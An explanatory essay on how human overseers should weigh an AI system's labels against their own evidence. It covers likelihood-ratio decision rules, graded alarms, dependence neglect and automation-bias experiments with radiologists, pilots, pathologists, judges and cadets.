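An overseer who inspects the evidence also has a threshold for how strong it must be before they act. In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, in which the operator uses a different threshold after each label. The operator should require less evidence to act after a positive label than after a negative one.

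We can calculate the size of the shift from the port's figures. With the scanner's threshold at 1.45, a "suspicious" label has a likelihood ratio of 9.6 and a "clear" label has a ratio of 0.31. Without the scanner, an inspector should open a container if their own evidence has a ratio above 2.45. After a "suspicious" label, the required ratio falls to 2.45/9.6, or 0.26, so the inspector should open the container unless their own evidence favours "harmless" by about 4 to 1. After a "clear" label, it rises to 2.45/0.31, or about 8. These adjusted ratios hold only if the inspector and the scanner make errors independently.

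Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much an operator who shifts perfectly can gain. If person and aid each have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, they reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. A rough formula for the best combined result is

combined d′ = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid² − 0.3 × d′ of person × d′ of aid)

Meyer and Kuchar also assume independent errors, so the real gains are probably smaller. If a person gives too little weight to a much better aid, the pair will perform worse than the aid could alone.

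This happened in the experiments reported in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017). Just over 110 people judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer before each image. Participants read in the instructions that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was right. Their accuracy rose from about 84% without the aid to about 90% with it, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

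Participants shifted their threshold in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. After an answer of "orange" it moved to −0.54, when the best position was −1.19, and after "blue" it moved to 0.60 instead of 1.19. Earlier studies of unaided detection had also found that people shift too little when researchers change the base rate or the payoffs.

Another model fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data almost equally well. In it, people who disagree with the aid defer to it a fixed proportion of the time, however strong their own evidence is. This matters for oversight because someone who shifts a threshold, even too little, overrules the aid mainly when the contrary evidence is strong, while someone who defers at a fixed rate is as likely to overrule it on weak evidence as on strong evidence. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the threshold model, mainly because the fixed-rate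 model fits best if people have no common tendency in how often they defer.

People fall further short of optimal performance when an aid is more reliable. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants worked with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. They used the 60% aid almost optimally, since it deserved little weight, but used the better ones very inefficiently. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, confirmed the pattern with 127 people. Performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped most. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) used a more realistic task and found that people used the aid even less efficiently than in the abstract experiments.

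At the other extreme, Meyer found in 2001 that students in a simulated factory kept responding to warnings unrelated to the machine's state. People seem to give all aids moderate weight, which is too much for a useless aid and too little for an excellent one. In most of these tasks, though, participants already had the evidence in front of them. Overseers who have to open a long document to check a label may defer much more.

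Overall accuracy can conceal these shifts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people evaluate hypotheses, using forensic analysts as its example. Recommendations changed how much evidence people required, even where performance looked the same. With the hypothesis-driven approach, people's thresholds stayed close to those of people working without AI. In forensic work, a lower threshold means more false accusations. But a good recommendation should change the threshold, so researchers can judge whether people moved too far only by comparing the shift with how informative the recommendation was.

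### Warnings with more than two levels

Dividing the scores into more than two levels keeps some of the information that a threshold discards. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such "likelihood alarm displays" in 1988. Participants did a steering task while watching a display of four numbers, which came from either a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An automated monitor graded the likelihood of a signal on four levels, from silence to an urgent alarm. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention and need not add to their mental load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarms improved monitoring when steering was difficult but did not improve steering.

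Of the later tests that Bartlett and McCarley cite, five found that people did better with graded warnings and two found no benefit. One of those two was Wickens and Colcombe's, which added an amber "maybe" to the red collision alert. In its first experiment, with 12 pilots, the extra level sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when it was hard, roughly the opposite of the 1988 result. The "maybe" covered 10 real conflicts and 11 harmless passes, so pilots could use it to decide where to look, but it was almost no help in deciding whether to act.

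Bartlett and McCarley gave some participants a number with each answer, such as "Orange 2.14", and others only the colour. Given how the researchers generated the scores, a strength of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while 0.1 meant odds of only 1.35 to 1. But in the first experiment, the aid raised d′ by 0.48 with numbers and by 0.55 without them, so participants apparently ignored the numbers.

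Participants were told only that higher numbers meant the aid was more likely to be right, and would have had to work out for themselves how much more likely. The result may therefore reflect the unexplained scores more than graded warnings in general. Changing the presentation may not help, however. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tried other ways of displaying an aid's judgements and found no effect on how much people depended on it.

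In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) found that graded warnings made performance worse when the system was 90% reliable. Students searched X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item. Each student used both a two-level alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and a four-level one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The system was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, depending on the group. The two alarms gave similar results at 70% and 80%. At 90%, students' sensitivity (d′) was only 1.87 with the four-level alarm, compared with about 2.8 with the two-level alarm and 2.56 for the system alone.

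Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages, "Warning" and "Possible safe", caused stress and confusion. In principle, the extra levels can't hurt, because a student could have read them as "Danger" and "Safe". At 90% reliability, "Danger" was right in 24 of 27 cases and "Warning" in only 3 of 7, so students had good reason to check the warnings but little reason to doubt the other messages. The ambiguity of a few messages may have weakened their trust in all of them.

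Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and two-level alarms for reliable ones. Each group had only six students, so a few unusual people could have produced the drop at 90%. The evidence for graded alarms at lower reliability is even weaker. Zhou found no significant advantage there and relies partly on interviews in which students asked for more information.

Extra levels are more clearly useful when each one leads to a different action. The port could open containers that score above 2.5, rescan those between 1 and 2.5, and pass the rest, so that inspectors would not have to decide how much weight to give a middling score. Bartlett and McCarley's participants and Zhou's students could answer only yes or no, so they had to turn every "perhaps" back into one of the two.

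## Deciding when the evidence should win

After a "suspicious" label, the port's inspector should open the container unless their own evidence favours "harmless" by about 4 to 1. That figure assumes unrelated errors, but the inspector and the scanner are judging the same scan and can make the same mistake. To allow for this, the odds formula needs one more term:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the label × likelihood ratio of the evidence, given the label

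The last ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is when the condition is present than when it is absent, among cases that received this label.

### Why "given the label" matters

Suppose a doctor listens to heart recordings without any AI. She hears nothing wrong in 40% of abnormal hearts and in 90% of healthy ones, so hearing nothing wrong has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. This figure may not apply when she disagrees with the AI's label "abnormal", because it describes her judgment without the AI.

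However, the healthy hearts that the AI flags are unusually likely to have a harmless murmur or a noisy recording, which can mislead a doctor too. Suppose she hears nothing wrong in only 60% of them. The AI flags almost every abnormal heart, so she still hears nothing wrong in about 40% of the flagged abnormal ones. Given the label, the ratio is therefore 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and her disagreement is weaker evidence than her general record suggests.

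### A worked case

The doctor works in the general practice, where 10% of patients have an abnormality. The label "abnormal" has a likelihood ratio of 8.8, so it raises the odds of an abnormality from 1/9 to 0.98. If missing an abnormality is four times as bad as referring a healthy patient to a specialist, she should refer anyone whose odds are above 1/4. This threshold, the action line, corresponds to a probability of 20%.

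She might now get contrary evidence in one of two ways. She could listen to the recording and hear nothing wrong, or she could order an ultrasound scan, which the AI never had, and find that it looks normal. Suppose a scan looks normal in 15% of flagged patients who have an abnormality and in 90% of those who don't, which gives a normal scan a likelihood ratio of 1/6.

| What the doctor learns | Ratio given the label | Odds of an abnormality | Probability | Refer? |
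|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label | – | 0.98 | 49% | Yes |
| She hears nothing wrong in the recording | 0.4/0.6 | 0.65 | 39% | Yes |
| The ultrasound looks normal | 1/6 | 0.16 | 14% | No |

So she should overrule the label if the ultrasound contradicts it, but not on the basis of her own listening. After listening, she should believe the label is probably wrong and still refer the patient, because missing a real case would do so much harm.

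In general, a positive label should yield when

likelihood ratio of the evidence, given the label < action line / odds after the label

Here the limit is 0.25/0.98, or 0.26, so the evidence must favour a healthy heart by about 4 to 1. In the specialist clinic, where half the patients have an abnormality, the evidence would have to favour a healthy heart by 35 to 1, so the normal ultrasound would not be enough. In the screening programme, the odds after the label are only 0.18, so the label doesn't justify a referral on its own.

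For a negative label the inequality reverses. The label "normal" lowers the odds in the general practice to about 0.004, so the doctor would need evidence of an abnormality with a ratio of about 67 to justify referring the patient.

Using the wrong ratio can change the decision. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the action line would be 0.5. A doctor who used her general ratio of 0.44 would put the odds at 0.43 and send the patient home, although the correct odds are 0.65, which is high enough for a referral.

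### Who had which data

An overseer has the best case for overruling a label when they have relevant data that the model lacked. Suppose the model labeled a sound recording and the overseer has an ultrasound. Errors in the two tend to have different causes, so the ultrasound's likelihood ratio given the model's label should be close to its ordinary likelihood ratio.

Having extra data is not enough, though. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large US city who can override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. The judges may know things the algorithm doesn't take into account, such as the defendant's mental health. The paper compares the rate of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) under each judge's decisions with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing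 the same share of defendants. In their overrides, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random.

The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably lay in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Still, the result suggests that knowing more about a case doesn't by itself justify overruling the label.

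When the overseer and the model read the same data, contrary evidence is usually weaker, as with the doctor's second listen. An important exception is a label that depends on a specific claim that is easy to check. If an AI marks a summary "inaccurate" because it gives the wrong date for a meeting, the overseer can look up the date in the source document. If the dates match, the objection is almost certainly mistaken, even though the model had the same document. The officials who rechecked the report on the Chinese ship may have been in this position, if the manifest plainly contradicted the chatbot.

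The model may also use data that the overseer cannot see or interpret, in which case finding no reason for the label is only weak evidence against it. Suppose the heart-sound AI responds partly to vibrations too low for people to hear. The doctor might then hear nothing wrong in 80% of flagged hearts that are abnormal and 90% of those that are healthy. The ratio is 0.89, so hearing nothing wrong lowers the odds of an abnormality only from 0.98 to 0.87.

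The doctor also can't tell from the recording whether the AI is responding to a diseased valve or to a hum from one brand of microphone. She has to rely on the system's record with patients and equipment like hers.

### When the label and the reading agree

Overlap also causes trouble when the overseer agrees with the AI. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and the label and the doctor's reading each have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an abnormality. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by both ratios gives 16/9, a probability of 64%. But if her reading adds no information to the label, multiplying by both ratios counts the same murmur twice. Her reading's likelihood ratio given the label is then 1, so the odds are 4/9 and the probability is 31%.

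Most real cases fall between these extremes. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe evidence as a set of cues and define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In their model, if the person's evidence and the AI's are equally informative, the correct method is to raise each likelihood ratio to the power 1/(1 + λ) before multiplying them. With half the cues shared, two ratios of 4 combine to about 6.3, which gives a probability of 41%.

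People who ignore the overlap between an AI's information and their own can do worse with the AI than without it, even if its output is informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains that showing people the AI's output does harm when they lose more by combining it badly with what they already know than they gain from the new information in it.

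In the model that Kong and colleagues use, an AI that is right less than about 82% of the time will make a person less accurate if that person is right 85% of the time, gives the AI full weight and ignores an overlap of 90%. If the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI will not lower the person's accuracy.

Separate evidence, on the other hand, can justify action when combined with the label, even if neither would alone. In the screening programme, the label gives odds of 0.18, and a symptom with a ratio of 4 would by itself give odds of 0.08. Both are below the action line of 0.25. If the symptom is independent of the recording, the two together give odds of 0.72, and the doctor should refer the patient. Amin and colleagues give a similar example of a rare disease that neither doctor nor AI could diagnose confidently enough to treat.

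### Accuracy on disagreements

An overseer will seldom know the likelihood ratio of their own reading given the label, but they can more simply count how often they and the system were each right when they disagreed. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this because it includes cases where they agreed and the overseer had no decision to make.

Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and the overseer in 80%, with independent errors, on a yes-or-no question. Only the system is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and only the overseer is right in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). They disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 69% of those. That share rises if they have more errors in common. If both are wrong in 6% of cases instead of 2%, they disagree in 18% of cases, and the system is right in 78% of those.

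These averages can hide a group of cases in which the overseer should win. In the example with independent errors, there are 26 disagreements in every 100 cases. Suppose the overseer had a document the model lacked in 6 of them, and was right in 5 of those 6 but in only 3 of the other 20. An overseer who overruled the model only when they had the extra document would get 94 answers right, compared with 90 for one who always deferred.

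Kong and colleagues studied disagreements in data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's response and could then change their answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the workers it assisted. When the workers disagreed with it, they adopted its answer 70% of the time. In a simulation, a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be correct followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%.

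The rule used the AI's measured accuracy on each question, which a worker couldn't know, but it still did slightly worse than always copying GPT-4o. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the actual workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read that model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense. Reading the argument behind a label may therefore be more useful than a confidence score when the system is weak.

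Outside an experiment, it can be hard to find out whether the AI or the overseer was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive labels and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive labels in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or become too deferential.

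Follow-up scans don't settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Fewer than 4% of patients had one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of the follow-up scans that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. To learn how good its overrides are, a hospital would need to send a random sample of disagreements to independent experts, preferably without telling them which verdict came from the AI.

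### Questions for the overseer

An overseer without exact figures can still work through the rule in order. For a positive label, the questions are:

1. Would the label alone justify acting, given how common the condition is and what each kind of error costs? If not, there is no need for contrary evidence.
2. Do I have relevant data that the model lacked? If so, how often would I see this in a flagged case that is real, and how often in a false alarm?
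3. If we had the same data, does the label rest on a specific claim that I can check? If it's a matter of judgement instead, who has usually been right when I disagreed with this system on similar cases?
4. If the label were right, would I expect to see the reason for it? If not, failing to see one counts for little.
5. Is all my evidence together strong enough to bring the odds below the action line? If not, the label stands, even if I think it is probably wrong.
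6. If it's close, can I cheaply get evidence of a different kind? The doctor who hears nothing wrong is left with odds of 0.65. A normal ultrasound would bring them down to about 0.11, if its errors are unrelated to hers, and save the patient a referral.

### An experiment with radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well professionals combine an AI's predictions with their own evidence. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and, unless they ruled it out, said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

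The researchers had radiologists read X-rays alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. The AI had only the X-ray, not the history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

Most participants (159) assessed 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated assessments let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's view of the same patient.

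On the two broad findings in the main analysis, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the correct answers by 4%.

The average is made up of gains and losses that cancel out. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when the prediction was close to zero, meaning that a finding was almost certainly absent, and hurt when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the finding was absent. Extra information can't make someone less accurate on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

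To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the repeated assessments:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own reading)

An ideal radiologist would have b = d = 1 and would use the AI's likelihood ratio given their own reading, which is the earlier rule with the two pieces of evidence in the opposite order. The best-fitting estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. With a weight of 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 8.8 counts as only about 1.8.

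Underweighting the AI's output can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists perform worse, because a radiologist who adjusts their judgment too little in the right direction still does at least as well as one who doesn't adjust it. The best-fitting model also included dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's output and one's own reading as independent evidence when both come from the same data.

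Dependence neglect can lead people to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist sees a shadow that raises her estimate to 60%. A well-calibrated AI then gives 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will go above 60%. But the AI already took the shadow into account. If the finding were present, the AI would usually give an X-ray with such a shadow a higher score, so she should probably go below 60%.

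In 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction supported one conclusion when taken alone and the opposite conclusion given the radiologist's own reading. In those cases, seeing the prediction made the radiologists less accurate, although it would have made an ideal reader more accurate. This is good evidence for dependence neglect, but its extent may vary between tasks. In the ChatBench data, Kong and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap completely, but could not measure the workers' awareness of it precisely because the overlap was small.

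Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the harm from errors and the cost of a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, one of the two findings, the best policy gave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Even when misses were treated as extremely harmful, radiologists took only about half the cases, most of them without the AI. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help. This is a reason not to show these predictions to these radiologists in the usual way, but better training or a different display could change the result.

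"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The researchers had few alternatives because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the existing tests for only some patients.

The AI's ranking depends heavily on this standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the consensus of the participants instead, the AI fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and 48th. That alternative may favour the participants, who could share the same mistakes, but it makes the claim that the AI beat most radiologists much less certain. It also weakens the estimate of underweighting, because an average AI should be given less weight than an excellent one. The lack of a clear average benefit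 from the AI is a more robust finding, since the AI's effect ranged from a very small improvement to a clear loss across the alternative standards.

The benefit of the clinical history disappeared when answers were scored against the consensus of participants who had seen only the X-ray. This isn't surprising, since a standard set without the history gives no credit for using it. But it's still unclear whether the history brought radiologists closer to the truth or only closer to experts who had read the same history.

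Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using 15 findings, scoring each probability only on whether it fell on the correct side of 50%. Accuracy by this measure was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so there may have been a small gain. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. This fits the rule for yielding, because overseers who misjudge their own reliability will also misjudge how much weight their disagreement deserves.

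The AI is also old. Agarwal and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026, but the model, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and reads only images. A newer system would probably be more accurate and could rank quite differently against radiologists. The errors in combining evidence are more likely to persist, since they come from the radiologists. If a newer system also read the clinical history, a radiologist would have a weaker case for overruling its label because of something in the notes, since the system would have had the same information.

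## Why overseers set contrary evidence aside

The radiologists that Agarwal and colleagues studied gave an AI's predictions about a quarter of the weight they deserved. In many other experiments, people followed wrong labels despite having access to contrary evidence. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the early 1990s, usually by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. The count doesn't show whether those people looked at the evidence. More time or a reminder might be enough for someone who never looked, but wouldn't help someone who looked and still followed the advice.

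### Two kinds of automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a label, or the absence of an alarm, without checking evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they take in the contrary evidence and follow the label anyway. The paper treats the weak form as negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference.

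Suppose the heart-sound AI in the general practice labels a recording "abnormal", but the patient's file already contains a normal ultrasound. A doctor who refers the patient without opening the file shows the weak form. If she reads the ultrasound result and still refers the patient because of the label, she shows the strong form, since the scan outweighs the label.

But if she has only listened to the recording and heard nothing wrong, a referral is still the right decision, and she can follow the label against her own reading without being biased. To diagnose the strong form, an experimenter therefore has to know how much weight the contrary evidence deserved, as well as whether the person saw it.

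For an error to count as automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues also require that a person in the overseer's role could have recognised the contrary evidence with reasonable effort. They exclude the wrongful killings linked to Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, because analysts reportedly had only seconds to check each target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think those reports were probably wrong and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. On either account, telling analysts to be more careful would not have addressed the cause.

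To tell the weak form from the strong one, researchers need a record of what people looked at, such as their clicks or eye movements. Each person's own verdict from before they saw the label also helps, but few experiments have both kinds of data.

### Cockpits and control rooms

In 1992, Mosier and colleagues had pilots respond to an engine fire in a simulator. Some pilots had an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine, and 75% of them did so. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made that mistake.

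Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a monitoring aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse than those who had only the gauges. They made omission errors, missing events because the aid had not pointed them out, and commission errors, following the aid's recommendation although their training and fully reliable gauges contradicted it. In the terms used for the port's scanner, they trusted the aid's misses in the first case and its false alarms in the second.

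People may make either error because they didn't look at the contrary evidence, and asking them afterwards doesn't establish whether they looked. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that many professional pilots who had shut down an engine after a false fire warning remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

Later experiments logged people's behaviour instead. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had people supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Some of those who accepted the diagnosis had not checked all the readings they needed. Others had checked them but discounted what they found, so automation bias seems to take both forms.

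Even a complete log is ambiguous, because people can open a reading without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey noted in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give contrary data too little weight or don't register it at all.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the gaze of 10 breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, with the AI, readers also looked at these cases fewer times and more briefly. The AI reduced their attention to these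 cases by flagging nothing.

False flags did much less harm. Readers maintained their specificity when the AI marked healthy tissue (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A reader can easily check a flag by looking at the marked area, but checking the absence of a flag requires searching the whole image. The study had only 10 readers and a test set full of AI errors, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary screening.

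### Wrong advice to doctors

The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers made up the suggested categories shown on screen, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

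| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably helped these radiologists, so the first column of percentages does not show how well they read mammograms alone, and the gap between the columns combines that help with the harm from wrong suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the error rate was far higher than in real systems and that the ratings had no consequences. The radiologists had also just seen the supposed AI get 10 out of 10 right, which was a good reason to trust it. The experiment is strong evidence that a wrong category can sway even experts, but accuracy figures can't show whether they stopped examining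 the image or examined it and deferred to the AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from the chatbot GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

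NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. So the training did not make these physicians immune to flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice, as with the mammograms.

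### An experiment with a first verdict

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test.

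The AI reduced the experts' average error. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong first answer in 29 cases and replaced a right one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 as an automation bias rate of 7% of the assisted estimates. The rate would be higher if it were calculated only from cases where the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right.

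Jovchevski and colleagues cite these 38 cases as examples of strong automation bias, because the experts had already reached the right answer independently. But the experts had done so two weeks earlier and may not have remembered their answers by the second session. Some could have glanced at the AI's figure and barely examined the tissue, which would be weak automation bias.

Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. The experts' unaided estimates were off by about 14 percentage points on average, so an answer near 25% could easily have fallen on the other side of 25% on a second attempt. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave up 46 correct diagnoses after seeing an AI's output, but deference can't explain 33 of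 those changes because the AI had agreed with the clinicians' first answer.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues came closer to isolating the strong form. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Participants first judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Those who switched to a wrong answer had at least looked at the evidence, because they had just used it to make their own judgment.

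In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the question, the public switched to the AI's answer in about 18% of the trials with wrong advice. For cadets the figure was about 8%. (The paper also gives 9.0% and 3.9%, which are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong.)

Military training may not explain the gap between the groups, because they differed in other ways. During five practice rounds on a question with two possible answers, the public was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, while cadets were right 77% of the time. People who are guessing have little reason to hold on to their first answer. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, though five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the survey later than the public, in 2025 instead of 2022, and by then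 many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told it was extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in training. The public made almost no distinction between the two.

### When the label shapes the evidence

Overseers can also look at the evidence and fail to notice that the label has distorted it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled highly sensitive to a drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians could have discovered this, since they learned the outcome after each patient.

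Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

The physicians' own choices had made the label look true. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, because more of the first group received the drug. Physicians who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To see the error, they had to compare only treated patients across the two groups, or treat both groups equally often. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports that in a second experiment the drug did nothing, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

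The same thing could happen at the port. If inspectors open every container labelled "suspicious" and hardly any labelled "clear", they will find nearly all their contraband in the suspicious ones, even if the scanner's labels are no better than chance.

### Why people follow the label

The oldest explanation is that following the label saves effort. This explains the weak form well, and also the breast-screening readers who looked less at cancers the AI had missed. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. When its advice was wrong, they made more errors than students without the system, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have shown the mistake. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as an AI's output gets harder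 to check. But saving effort can't explain why some people in the life-support experiment discounted readings they had already checked.

Anchoring could explain why overseers set contrary evidence aside, since it affects even people who think about the evidence. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that pathologists, in their final answers, gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. With a 10-second countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Time pressure did not make wrong reversals more common, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points instead of 19.

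Rosbach and colleagues interpret the pull towards the AI as anchoring. However, the pathologists gave their own estimates and the AI's roughly equal weight, as people should when two estimates are about equally good and have unrelated errors. A clearer test of anchoring would use a number that people know to be uninformative, as the original research did.

Another explanation is that people regard machines as authorities. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Participants first judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate with them. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when an AI advised it. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

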